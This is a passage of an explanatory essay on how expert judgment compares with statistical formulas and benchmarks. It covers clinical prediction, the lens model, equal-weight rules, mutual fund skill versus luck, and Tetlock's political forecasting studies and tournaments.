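Much of this evidence is also old. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of predictions about offending and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and 89% had serious flaws. Many had used legal or administrative decisions in place of professional judgment. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) therefore limited their meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, to studies that directly compared structured risk assessment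 tools with unaided judgment. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments of the risk that someone would offend, the tools were significantly more accurate for violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind. The result held after the researchers allowed for study quality.

Formulas have done less well against doctors. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and statistical models predicted patients' outcomes. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. AUC is the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a random patient who later has the outcome than to a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

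| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | No clear difference | Professional better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, as counted by Recht | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, as counted by Recht | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Grove's team required a gap of about five percentage points and Colunga-Lozano's team required statistical significance. Nearly all the medical studies also had a high risk of bias. But *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found much the same for diagnosis. In 36 of its 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. The rule missed fewer in only two, by wrongly labelling more healthy people as ill.

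One possible reason is that doctors can examine the patient while the rule uses only a few recorded findings, so the comparison may not meet Meehl's requirement that both have the same information. The models did have one clear advantage, in that they estimated the size of the risk more accurately in the four studies that compared calibration. A doctor may therefore know which of two patients is in more danger without knowing how much danger either is in, much as DellaVigna and Pope's online workers ranked the incentives well but misjudged the scores.

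### Why formulas do well

Recht argues that scoring by averages nearly guarantees the formula's success. Suppose 100 applicants to a course have identical records and 70 of them will pass. A rule that predicts a pass for all of them will be right 70 times. A tutor who sees only the records and tries to be realistic by predicting 70 passes and 30 failures can expect to be right about 58 times (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). Predicting anything other than the most common outcome lowers accuracy unless the tutor can tell the applicants apart in some other way. Meehl thought clinicians regularly made this kind of mistake by ignoring base rates when they discussed individual patients.

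The argument applies only to the best possible rule for the given information, and an actual formula may fall well short of that rule. People build formulas from a limited number of past cases, and future cases may not resemble them. Researchers therefore have to measure how far real judges fall short of real formulas, and why.

Psychologists measure it with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It treats both the outcome and the judge's prediction as weighted sums of the same cues, the pieces of information about each case. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting equation, which Tucker published in 1964:

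r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- **Achievement (r_a)** is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- **Predictability (R_e)** is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best fits them.
- **Consistency (R_s)** is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces those predictions.
- **Knowledge (G)** is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
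- **C** is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the predictions that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge uses valid information that the sums miss.

A judge who perfectly follows a complicated rule, and so gives the same wine the same score every time, will still score below 1 on this measure of consistency, because a weighted sum can't fully reproduce the rule.

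Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' university grades from their school grades, a test score and an interview rating. The best weighted sum of the three correlates 0.70 with the university grades. The officer's knowledge is 0.80, the officer's consistency is 0.75, and C is zero. Achievement is then 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42, compared with the formula's 0.70. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.56, and better weights could close the rest of the gap. If the officer also noticed something useful that the three cues missed, so that C was 0.10, achievement would rise from 0.42 to about 0.47.

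Karelaia and Hogarth collected these numbers for 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly. Achievement averaged 0.55 and predictability 0.79, which means the typical judge explained about 30% of the variance in outcomes and the best weighted sum about 62%. Knowledge averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and C only 0.05. Wrong weights and inconsistency reduced judges' accuracy about equally.

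The gap of 0.24 somewhat exaggerates the formula's advantage, because a sum fitted to one set of cases does a little worse on new ones. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues. Knowledge averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more. Since every field study had more than three, professionals probably have more trouble weighting cues than the overall average suggests.

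### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If inconsistency makes a judge less accurate, a researcher should be able to improve on the judge without knowing the right answers. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg, who had earlier compared psychologists with secretaries, tested this on 29 clinicians. The clinicians used the 11 scales of an MMPI profile to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients with independent diagnoses. Goldberg worked out the weights that each clinician appeared to give the scales, used those weights to diagnose new cases, and compared the results with the clinician's own diagnoses of the same cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

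Researchers call this bootstrapping. In the lens equation, it means setting consistency to 1, which leaves G × R_e, the 0.56 already calculated for the admissions officer. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, the models averaged 0.64 and the judges 0.55.

Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result. Another possible explanation is that clinicians consistently apply complicated but mistaken rules, such as reading special meaning into two scales when both are high, and a weighted sum leaves those rules out. Under either explanation, the clinicians' departures from their own average policy did more harm than good.

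Replacing judges with linear models of their own judgments usually improves accuracy modestly. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined results from 52 tasks chosen to resemble real decisions, leaving out any in which judges received feedback. Using the models raised the correlation between predictions and outcomes by 0.07 on average, and the model did at least as well as the judge in about four fifths of the tasks. Modelling weather forecasters did not improve predictions of temperature and rainfall.

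A formula that models an expert's judgments can't supply knowledge the expert lacks. In a study by Einhorn, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and Einhorn compared their judgments with how long the patients lived. Karelaia and Hogarth cite his work as an example of abysmal expert accuracy. Models of the pathologists' judgments did no better than the pathologists themselves.

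### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes went further and questioned whether a formula needs carefully chosen weights. Karelaia and Hogarth cite his 1974 paper with Corrigan for the view that equal weights are generally a good default. To use them, a researcher puts the cues on a common scale, makes sure that high values all point towards the same outcome, and adds them up. Burgess's parole score used equal weights.

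Equal weighting works because weighted sums of the same cues tend to be similar. If three unrelated cues should have weights of 1, 2 and 3, an equal-weight score will still correlate 0.93 with the ideal score. If the cues instead correlate 0.3 with one another, as school grades and test scores might, the figure rises to 0.97. In the lens equation, the equal-weight rule in these examples therefore has a knowledge of at least 0.93 and perfect consistency, so the product of the two is also at least 0.93. For human judges, that product averaged 0.66.

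Equal weights can outperform fitted ones on new cases, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Equal weights do badly when one cue matters far more than the others. With ideal weights of 1, 1 and 10, the correlation between the equally weighted score and the ideal one drops to 0.69, and a person who followed only the dominant cue would do better. Someone also has to know which cues matter and in which direction, and that knowledge often comes from experts.

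### Broken legs and private information

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will rightly ignore the formula, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter as much.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts, but he insisted on counting how often their exceptions turned out to be right. An example with 1,000 Fridays shows why. The prediction that the professor will go is correct on 900 of them. If the professor has a broken leg on ten Fridays, a friend who overrides the formula only on those ten will be correct 910 times. But if the friend also overrides it on 50 other Fridays because the professor looks tired, and tiredness makes no difference, the total will fall to about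 869. An override improves accuracy only when the formula is more likely than not to be wrong in that case. A broken leg easily meets this condition, but facts that decisive are rare, and most of what strikes a professional as exceptional is much weaker evidence.

Professionals can also have ordinary information that the formula lacks. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), an economics paper, reports that in psychological research, formulas still outperformed clinicians who had additional facts about the patient. The near tie between doctors and models suggests that this does not always hold. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with more than three cues, achievement averaged 0.62 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when the researchers supplied them as numbers. The gap may have other causes, since the tasks differed,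 but it fits the idea that people are better at gathering information than at combining it.

Experts can help choose and collect the formula's inputs, a role that Meehl's comparison does not test. A clinician may have to observe a patient's expression or behaviour before there is anything to enter into the formula, and someone has to propose the cues. A good sociologist may also be worth hiring to choose the 21 facts, even if adding them up doesn't require one. Recht warns that relying on algorithms can erode expertise, which would eventually affect this work too.

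A good decision requires more than an accurate prediction. The 2024 economics paper points out that psychologists have compared assessments of medical risk, not the treatments that doctors then chose. Two patients with the same risk may want different treatments, and a formula that predicts risk cannot determine which treatment is better for each patient.

### Losing to a formula and outperforming a novice

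A professional who is less accurate than a formula may still be far better than a beginner. Suppose a new admissions officer has a knowledge of 0.50 and a consistency of 0.60. With the same applicants, the new officer's achievement is 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.21, half the experienced officer's 0.42. Both are less accurate than the formula, but a university without a formula should prefer the experienced officer.

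The lens studies contain some evidence on real experts and novices. The first four rows below are Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, and the last two are calculated from those averages using the equation.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Predictability of the task | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Achievement lost through inconsistency | 0.09 | 0.14 |
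| Achievement gained from information outside the weighted sum | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The experts seem to have used valid information that the weighted sums missed, as defenders of clinical judgment would expect, but this information did not quite make up for their inconsistency. On these figures, a model should outperform an expert by about 0.02 and a novice by about 0.13. Kaufmann and Wittmann used a differently chosen set of studies and found average gains of 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices. The estimate for experts was so uncertain that the true gain could be zero.

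The novices in the table often worked on simple laboratory tasks, whereas the experts tended to face less predictable ones, so the table doesn't show that novices know more. After adjusting for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate overall. Even that adjustment can't correct for the two groups mostly judging different things. Few of the studies Kaufmann and Wittmann collected gave both groups the same task. In one that did, ten clinicians and five students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their Rorschach responses. Both groups did better than the models of themselves, by 0.14 to 0.19, but those margins alone don't show which group was more accurate.

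## Separating skill from luck: fund managers and stock pickers

The simple benchmark for a fund manager is an index fund, which holds every share in a market in proportion to its value and so requires no judgment. Funds publish their returns, which are a much clearer criterion than a psychiatric diagnosis or the quality of a wine. But skill is hard to separate from luck, because share prices move for so many unforeseeable reasons that managers without skill often have good records and skilled managers often have poor ones.

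### How long luck can last

Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the index in any year. The chance of winning ten years running is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one of the 1,000 will do it.

Suppose a manager has a true edge of 2% a year. The actual margin over the index varies from year to year, and investors call its standard deviation the tracking error. If the tracking error is 6%, the manager will beat the index in about 63% of years. The economist John Cochrane points out in notes on fund performance that the effect of luck on an average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years. After T years, the average margin has a standard error of 6/√T, so the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, should be about 2√T/6. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they rule out luck, which would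 take this manager 36 years.

A manager whose expected t-statistic is 2 after 36 years has only an even chance of passing a test that requires a t-statistic of 2 at that point, because luck is as likely to push the actual result below 2 as above it. About one in seven managers with this edge will trail the index over their first ten years.

A perfect ten-year run is weak evidence too, since the skilled manager has only a 1% chance of one. If 50 of the 1,000 managers had the 2% edge, they would produce 0.5 perfect runs on average, and the other 950 would produce 0.9. A client who hired a manager for a perfect record would probably be hiring someone without the edge.

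### Comparing hundreds of records with chance

Researchers get around this problem by studying many funds together. They also adjust for risk, because a fund full of risky shares will earn more than the index in good years without any skill. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, did this with the equation

fund return − safe return = α + β × (market return − safe return) + error

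Here β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, and α (alpha) is the average return left over. Someone who picks shares at random and holds them should have an alpha of about zero.

Jensen studied 10 to 20 years of returns for each of 115 American funds. Their average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses and −0.4% when he added back all expenses except brokers' commissions. Three funds had significantly positive alphas after expenses, but chance alone would produce five or six. That count is weak evidence against skill, because a manager with the 2% edge described above would average a t-statistic of only 1.5 after 20 years, which is too low to be significant. The average alpha is more informative and shows that the funds did not pick shares well enough to cover the cost of their research and trading. Jensen's sample left out funds that closed before 1964, which probably made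 the industry look better than it was.

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, included funds that had closed, which made up about a third of the 1,892 he studied. Each January from 1963 to 1993, he sorted funds into ten groups by their previous year's return and followed each group for the next year. The best group then outperformed the worst by about 8 percentage points, which looks like strong evidence of skill.

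Carhart explained most of the gap in returns between the previous year's best and worst funds without appealing to skill. About 4.6 percentage points came from the types of shares the funds held, mainly shares that had risen over the previous year. Such shares tend to keep rising for a while, an effect called momentum, so a fund that happens to own last year's winners will probably have another good year. Funds that seemed to pursue momentum deliberately did no better after costs. Expenses accounted for another 0.7 points and trading costs for 1.0. Nearly all of the remainder came from the worst tenth of funds, which kept doing badly even after Carhart allowed for their high costs. More than 80% of the funds in the best tenth dropped out of it each year, compared with the 90% expected from random reshuffling.

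Even the unadjusted pattern has since faded. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (Choi and Zhao, 2021) reproduced Carhart's results for the period he studied but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018.

### Simulated luck

A test of persistence can miss real skill because one year's ranking is mostly noise. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore used each fund's whole history between 1984 and 2006. They adjusted the returns so that every fund had a true alpha of zero but its returns still varied as much as before. They then built an artificial history for all the funds from randomly drawn months and calculated the alphas that luck alone produced. After repeating this 10,000 times, they compared the simulated alphas with the real ones.

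After costs, the comparison suggested that few managers had enough skill to cover what their funds charged. Before expenses, there were more very good and very bad records than luck could explain. The results were consistent with skill varying among managers with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. On that estimate, about one manager in six has a true edge above 1.25% a year before expenses, and one in 44 has an edge above 2.5%.

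A spread of that size would be very hard to detect from one year to the next. If the tracking error is 6%, the reliability of a single year's result is 1.25² / (1.25² + 6²), or 0.04. Over ten years, the reliability would rise to 0.30.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes analyzing eight years of results for about 25 advisers at a firm that managed money for wealthy clients. The advisers' yearly bonuses depended on these results. Kahneman correlated their rankings in every pair of years, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.01. He concluded that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill. He was right about the yearly bonuses, but with so few advisers, the average correlation has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. The advisers could have differed in skill as much as Fama and French's managers and still produced this result.

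### The share of skilled managers

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, used data on 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006 to estimate how many managers are skilled. Their method subtracts the expected number of lucky funds from the number that look skilled. In one illustration, 75% of funds have a true alpha of zero, and the test is set so that 5% of those will look skilled by luck. Lucky funds therefore make up 3.75% of the total. If 5.6% of all funds look skilled, a little under 2% really are.

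To use the method, they first had to estimate the share of funds with zero alpha. They used each fund's p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce its record. The p-values of funds with zero alpha are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of good and bad funds cluster near 0, so they could estimate that share from the number of high p-values.

| True alpha | After all costs | With fund expenses added back |
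|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 24.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero | 75.4% | 85.9% |
| Above zero | 0.6% | 9.6% |

A manager with zero alpha after all costs has picked shares well enough to cover the trading costs and fees, which a random picker would not do, but the fund company keeps the benefit. The first column therefore does not show that 99% of managers have no skill.

The 0.6% is also probably too low. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) tested the method on simulated funds and found that it classified 65% of those with true alphas of 2% or −2% as having zero alpha. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) found that Fama and French's test can also fail to detect skill, even when some funds have large true alphas. It also found that a rival simulation method from 2006 reports skill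 far too often when none exists. These tests leave the number of skilled managers uncertain, but the poor average return to investors is much better established.

### The latest scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500 index of large American companies, regularly counts how many active funds beat its indices. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Over the five years to the end of 2025, 89% did, according to Edwards's *SPIVA By the Numbers*. Managers did better in other markets, such as emerging markets, where only 38% of American funds trailed their index in the first half of 2026.

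Fees only partly explain why most funds trail the index. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 67% of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 before fees. Most funds can trail an index even if the average dollar invested does not, for example when a few giant companies drive the index's gains and most managers hold proportionally less of them than the index does.

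The results also depend on how funds are counted. S&P treats a fund that closes during the period as an underperformer, however well it did before closing, and gives all funds equal weight regardless of size. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study by three finance professors who counted closed funds' returns up to closure, weighted funds by their assets and compared them with real index funds. They found that 43% of the money in American share funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, whereas S&P found that 15% of the funds did. Both figures are below half. S&P profits from index funds and the association represents active managers, so each has an interest in its own method.

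S&P also tracks whether the same funds stay on top. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, give these results for funds investing in large companies:

| Starting position | Years it had to last | Funds that stayed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half in 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 49% | 25% |
| Top quarter in 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 29% | 6.25% |
| Top half in 2021 | 2022 to 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
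| Top quarter in 2021 | 2022 to 2025 | 0% | 0.4% |

The scorecard's results don't reliably separate skill from luck, because the chance figures assume that funds succeed or fail independently, while funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. The scorecard presents the five-year results as evidence that success is usually luck, but by the same reasoning the three-year results would be evidence of skill. Of the large-company funds that ranked in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022, 49% ranked in the top quarter for the next three years. Luck in picking individual companies would not produce so many reversals, but a shared preference for one type of company, which did badly and then recovered, easily could. Without Carhart's kind of adjustment, persistence in the rankings is weak evidence about skill.

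### Skill measured in dollars

In 2004, the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green offered a different explanation for poor returns to investors. Suppose a skilled manager can beat the market by 3% before fees with $100 million, and charges 1%. Investors keep 2%, so more of them invest. As the fund grows, its orders move prices against it and the manager runs out of good ideas. At $1 billion, the edge has fallen to 1%, equal to the fee, and new investors have no reason to join. The fund's alpha after fees is now zero, although the manager is as skilled as before.

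Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore argued in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) for measuring skill as a fund's return above its benchmark before fees, multiplied by the fund's size. The manager in the example extracts $10 million a year from the market. A manager who beats the benchmark by 1% before fees on $50 million extracts only $0.5 million, though investors in both funds earn zero alpha. On this measure, Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year and that differences between funds lasted for up to ten years.

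Some of Barras and colleagues' results fit the theory. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, an estimated 18% were skilled in the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4% in the five years after it. Part of that drop could be due to earlier good luck that didn't last, since investors choose funds with good records.

The theory explains bad funds less well. It predicts that investors will withdraw money until no fund has a negative alpha, but Barras and colleagues found that almost a quarter of funds had one, often for long periods. Fama and French rejected most of the theory's predictions about returns, and found that funds as a group trailed comparable passive portfolios by about 0.8% to 1% a year after costs. Investors are evidently slow to leave poor funds, although new money may well remove the advantage of good ones.

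### Why competition hides skill

A fund's result depends on who else is trading. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. Index funds earn that return, so active investors as a group must earn it too. Fama and French point out that an active investor can therefore beat the market only at the expense of other active investors.

Suppose professionals earn 4 percentage points more a year than amateurs before costs. If each group holds half of the actively invested money, the professionals beat the index by 2 points and the amateurs trail it by 2. If the amateurs' share falls to a tenth, the professionals beat the index by only 0.4 points and the amateurs trail it by 3.6. The professionals are still 4 points better than the amateurs, but after a 1% fee their clients do worse than the index.

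An advantage of 0.4 points would also be hard to detect. Fama and French's estimates for all funds together, weighted by size and before expenses, were close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.65 points either way. A professional who matches the index may be much better than an amateur who picks shares. An amateur who buys an index fund, however, gets the market return at prices set largely by professionals competing with one another.

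This arithmetic shows only that competition could hide a large gap, so researchers have to look at how amateurs trade to find out whether one exists. Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Before trading costs, frequent traders did about as well as the others. The main mistake was trading too much, which a beginner could correct without learning anything about companies.

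*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared amateurs and professionals more directly, using the complete record of trades on Taiwan's stock exchange from 1995 to 1999. Trading cost individuals 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points after commissions and taxes. Commissions and taxes made up about two thirds of the individuals' loss, and roughly a quarter, or one point a year, came from being on the wrong side of trades. Professionals in that market did have an advantage over amateurs, and part of their gain came from amateurs' losses.

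The amateurs in both studies were mostly laypeople. Neither study compared experienced managers with recent finance graduates who had the same money, research and trading costs, so the evidence that professionals outperform amateurs doesn't show that years of managing money improve performance beyond what training does.

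## Scoring forecasts against benchmarks: political experts

Political experts are harder to score than fund managers, who publish their returns, because they rarely make claims precise enough to check. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, a warning that a policy "might" lead to war could mean a probability of 10% or 90%. But political experts don't trade against one another, so competition can't hide their skill as it does in the stock market. If they foresee events better than other people, their answers to precise questions should show it.

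The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting precise forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. The group made about 28,000 predictions, most of which Tetlock could check by 2003. The questions included whether a coup would oust Mikhail Gorbachev and whether Canada would break up, according to a review quoted in *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage.

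A question usually had three possible outcomes. For economic growth, they might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 6, 3 and 1 meant 60%, 30% and 10%. Tetlock then scored calibration and discrimination (whether the expert gave high probabilities to the outcomes that happened and low ones to the rest).

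### The experts against each benchmark

| Benchmark | How the average expert did |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on all three outcomes | Slightly better |
| Base rates | Little or no better |
| Extrapolation of the recent past | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Much worse |
| Professionals from other fields | About the same |
| Briefed undergraduates | Clearly better |

Accounts of the study disagree about the first row. Cato Unbound reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing, but according to a passage reposted by Isegoria, the experts did worse than if they had assigned equal odds to every outcome. That passage seems to refer only to calibration. If the three outcomes happen about equally often, a constant one-in-three forecast is almost perfectly calibrated, so experts can be less well calibrated than that forecast and still have useful knowledge.

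Suppose an expert answers 100 questions, each with three possible outcomes, and gives one outcome an 80% chance each time. That outcome happens 60 times. The expert's average Brier score for those outcomes is 0.28, where lower is better, compared with 0.31 for someone who always says one in three. If the expert had said 95%, the score would have been 0.36. The expert's chosen outcome happens nearly twice as often as chance would predict, but an expert who gave it any probability above about 87% would be so overconfident as to score worse than the guesser.

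According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts also gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. This helps explain why they lost to a rule that predicted more of the same. The statistical models, which estimated how each variable depended on its own past values and on other variables, won by a wide margin. They probably had the advantage mainly on questions with long runs of data. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes geopolitics as poorly suited to algorithms, because much of the data is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable.

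Tetlock tested whether specialist knowledge helped by also asking experts about regions and subjects outside their own fields. They predicted about as accurately as the specialists in those fields. Years of experience made no difference either. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that extra knowledge stops improving predictions "disconcertingly quickly", and that top academics are probably no better at predicting than attentive newspaper readers.

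The undergraduates, from the University of California, Berkeley, did far worse than the experts. But they were closer to laypeople than to trained novices, so the gap shows that education and following the news help, not that years in the profession do.

Popular summaries usually leave out the undergraduates. In his column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) again described Tetlock's specialists as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". That is fair to the average expert, but it suggests that anyone could do as well. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Uninformed people don't guess at random. The undergraduates must have scored close to chance or below it, and DellaVigna and Pope's online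 workers had larger errors than a random guess. An expert who barely beats chance may therefore still be well ahead of a layperson.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had screened out questions experts would find too obvious, and so tested them only where they disagreed or were unsure. He later wrote on Econlib (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, since they left out absurd possibilities such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Caplan is right that easier questions would have widened the experts' lead over chance, and probably over the undergraduates too. But extrapolation would also have done well on easy questions, so including them might not have helped the experts beat it.

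### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

Style of thinking, not credentials or politics, explained the differences in accuracy among Tetlock's experts. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling some experts hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, but they were still much less accurate than the statistical models.

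Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. When a forecast proved wrong, they changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required given their earlier statements, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs often said that they had nearly been right, or had made a sensible mistake. Tetlock adjusted the scores to give credit for near misses and found that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between the two groups.

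However, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs evidently made large errors in different directions, which cancelled out in the average. A client should prefer a fox as a sole adviser but has less reason to care when averaging a large panel's forecasts.

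Open-mindedness also made some forecasts worse. When Tetlock broke a question about Quebec's separation from Canada into many detailed scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. Foxes could imagine more ways for things to happen and gave each too much weight.

Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy. Experts who appeared more often in the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock describes an inverse relationship between the marks of good judgment and the qualities the media value in pundits. Foxes make dull guests because they see both sides. The correlation doesn't establish whether fame makes experts overconfident or whether producers book experts who are already overconfident.

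### The forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, because he had promised them anonymity to secure their cooperation and there were no public winners or losers. The next large test was a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. University teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won.

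*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the first year. They needed a university degree but not a career in politics. They chose which questions to answer, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise their answers until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a 45-minute course in probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

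After the first year, the project named its 60 most accurate forecasters (the top 2%) superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, halved to match the scale used in earlier sections.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
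| Untrained, in teams | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

The superforecasters' scores did not fall back at all in their second year. If they had only been lucky in the first, their scores would have fallen to the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports this result two years in a row. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. By contrast, more than 80% of Carhart's top funds dropped out of the top tenth each year.

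The project could identify skilled forecasters because it asked many questions. It ranked people after a season of about nine months with over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). If one political question measures skill with a reliability of 0.09, as one forecast by DellaVigna and Pope's academics did, then 100 questions together have a reliability of about 0.91, compared with only about 0.30 for ten years of a fund's returns.

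Even with a reliability of 0.91, the superforecasters' scores should have regressed slightly toward the mean. They didn't, probably because the superforecasters now worked with other top performers, knew they had been chosen and had a title to defend. Nobody randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to the same treatment, so the gap between superforecasters and other trained teams reflects both the skill that got the superforecasters selected and the benefits of being selected.

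Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimated how much each part of the strategy contributed. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the project's advantage over forecasters in the rival programmes. Training improved accuracy by about 10% over no training, and working in teams or betting markets improved it by about 10% over working alone. Better methods of combining forecasts added 35% over a simple average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added.

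The combining method that added the 35% pushes the group's probability away from 50%. If several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, that evidence together justifies more than 70%. The method adjusts the odds, which for 70% are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Squaring them, for example, gives 5.44, or a probability of 84%. The right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If they have all read the same article, 70% should stay at 70%.

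The closest comparison with working professionals came from a betting market inside the intelligence community, where analysts could use classified information. AI Impacts quotes a report that the Good Judgment Project beat this market by 25% or 30%. That is impressive for outsiders using public sources, but the result compares two systems for combining forecasts, so it doesn't show that a typical superforecaster was better than a typical analyst.

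### Noise, bias and information

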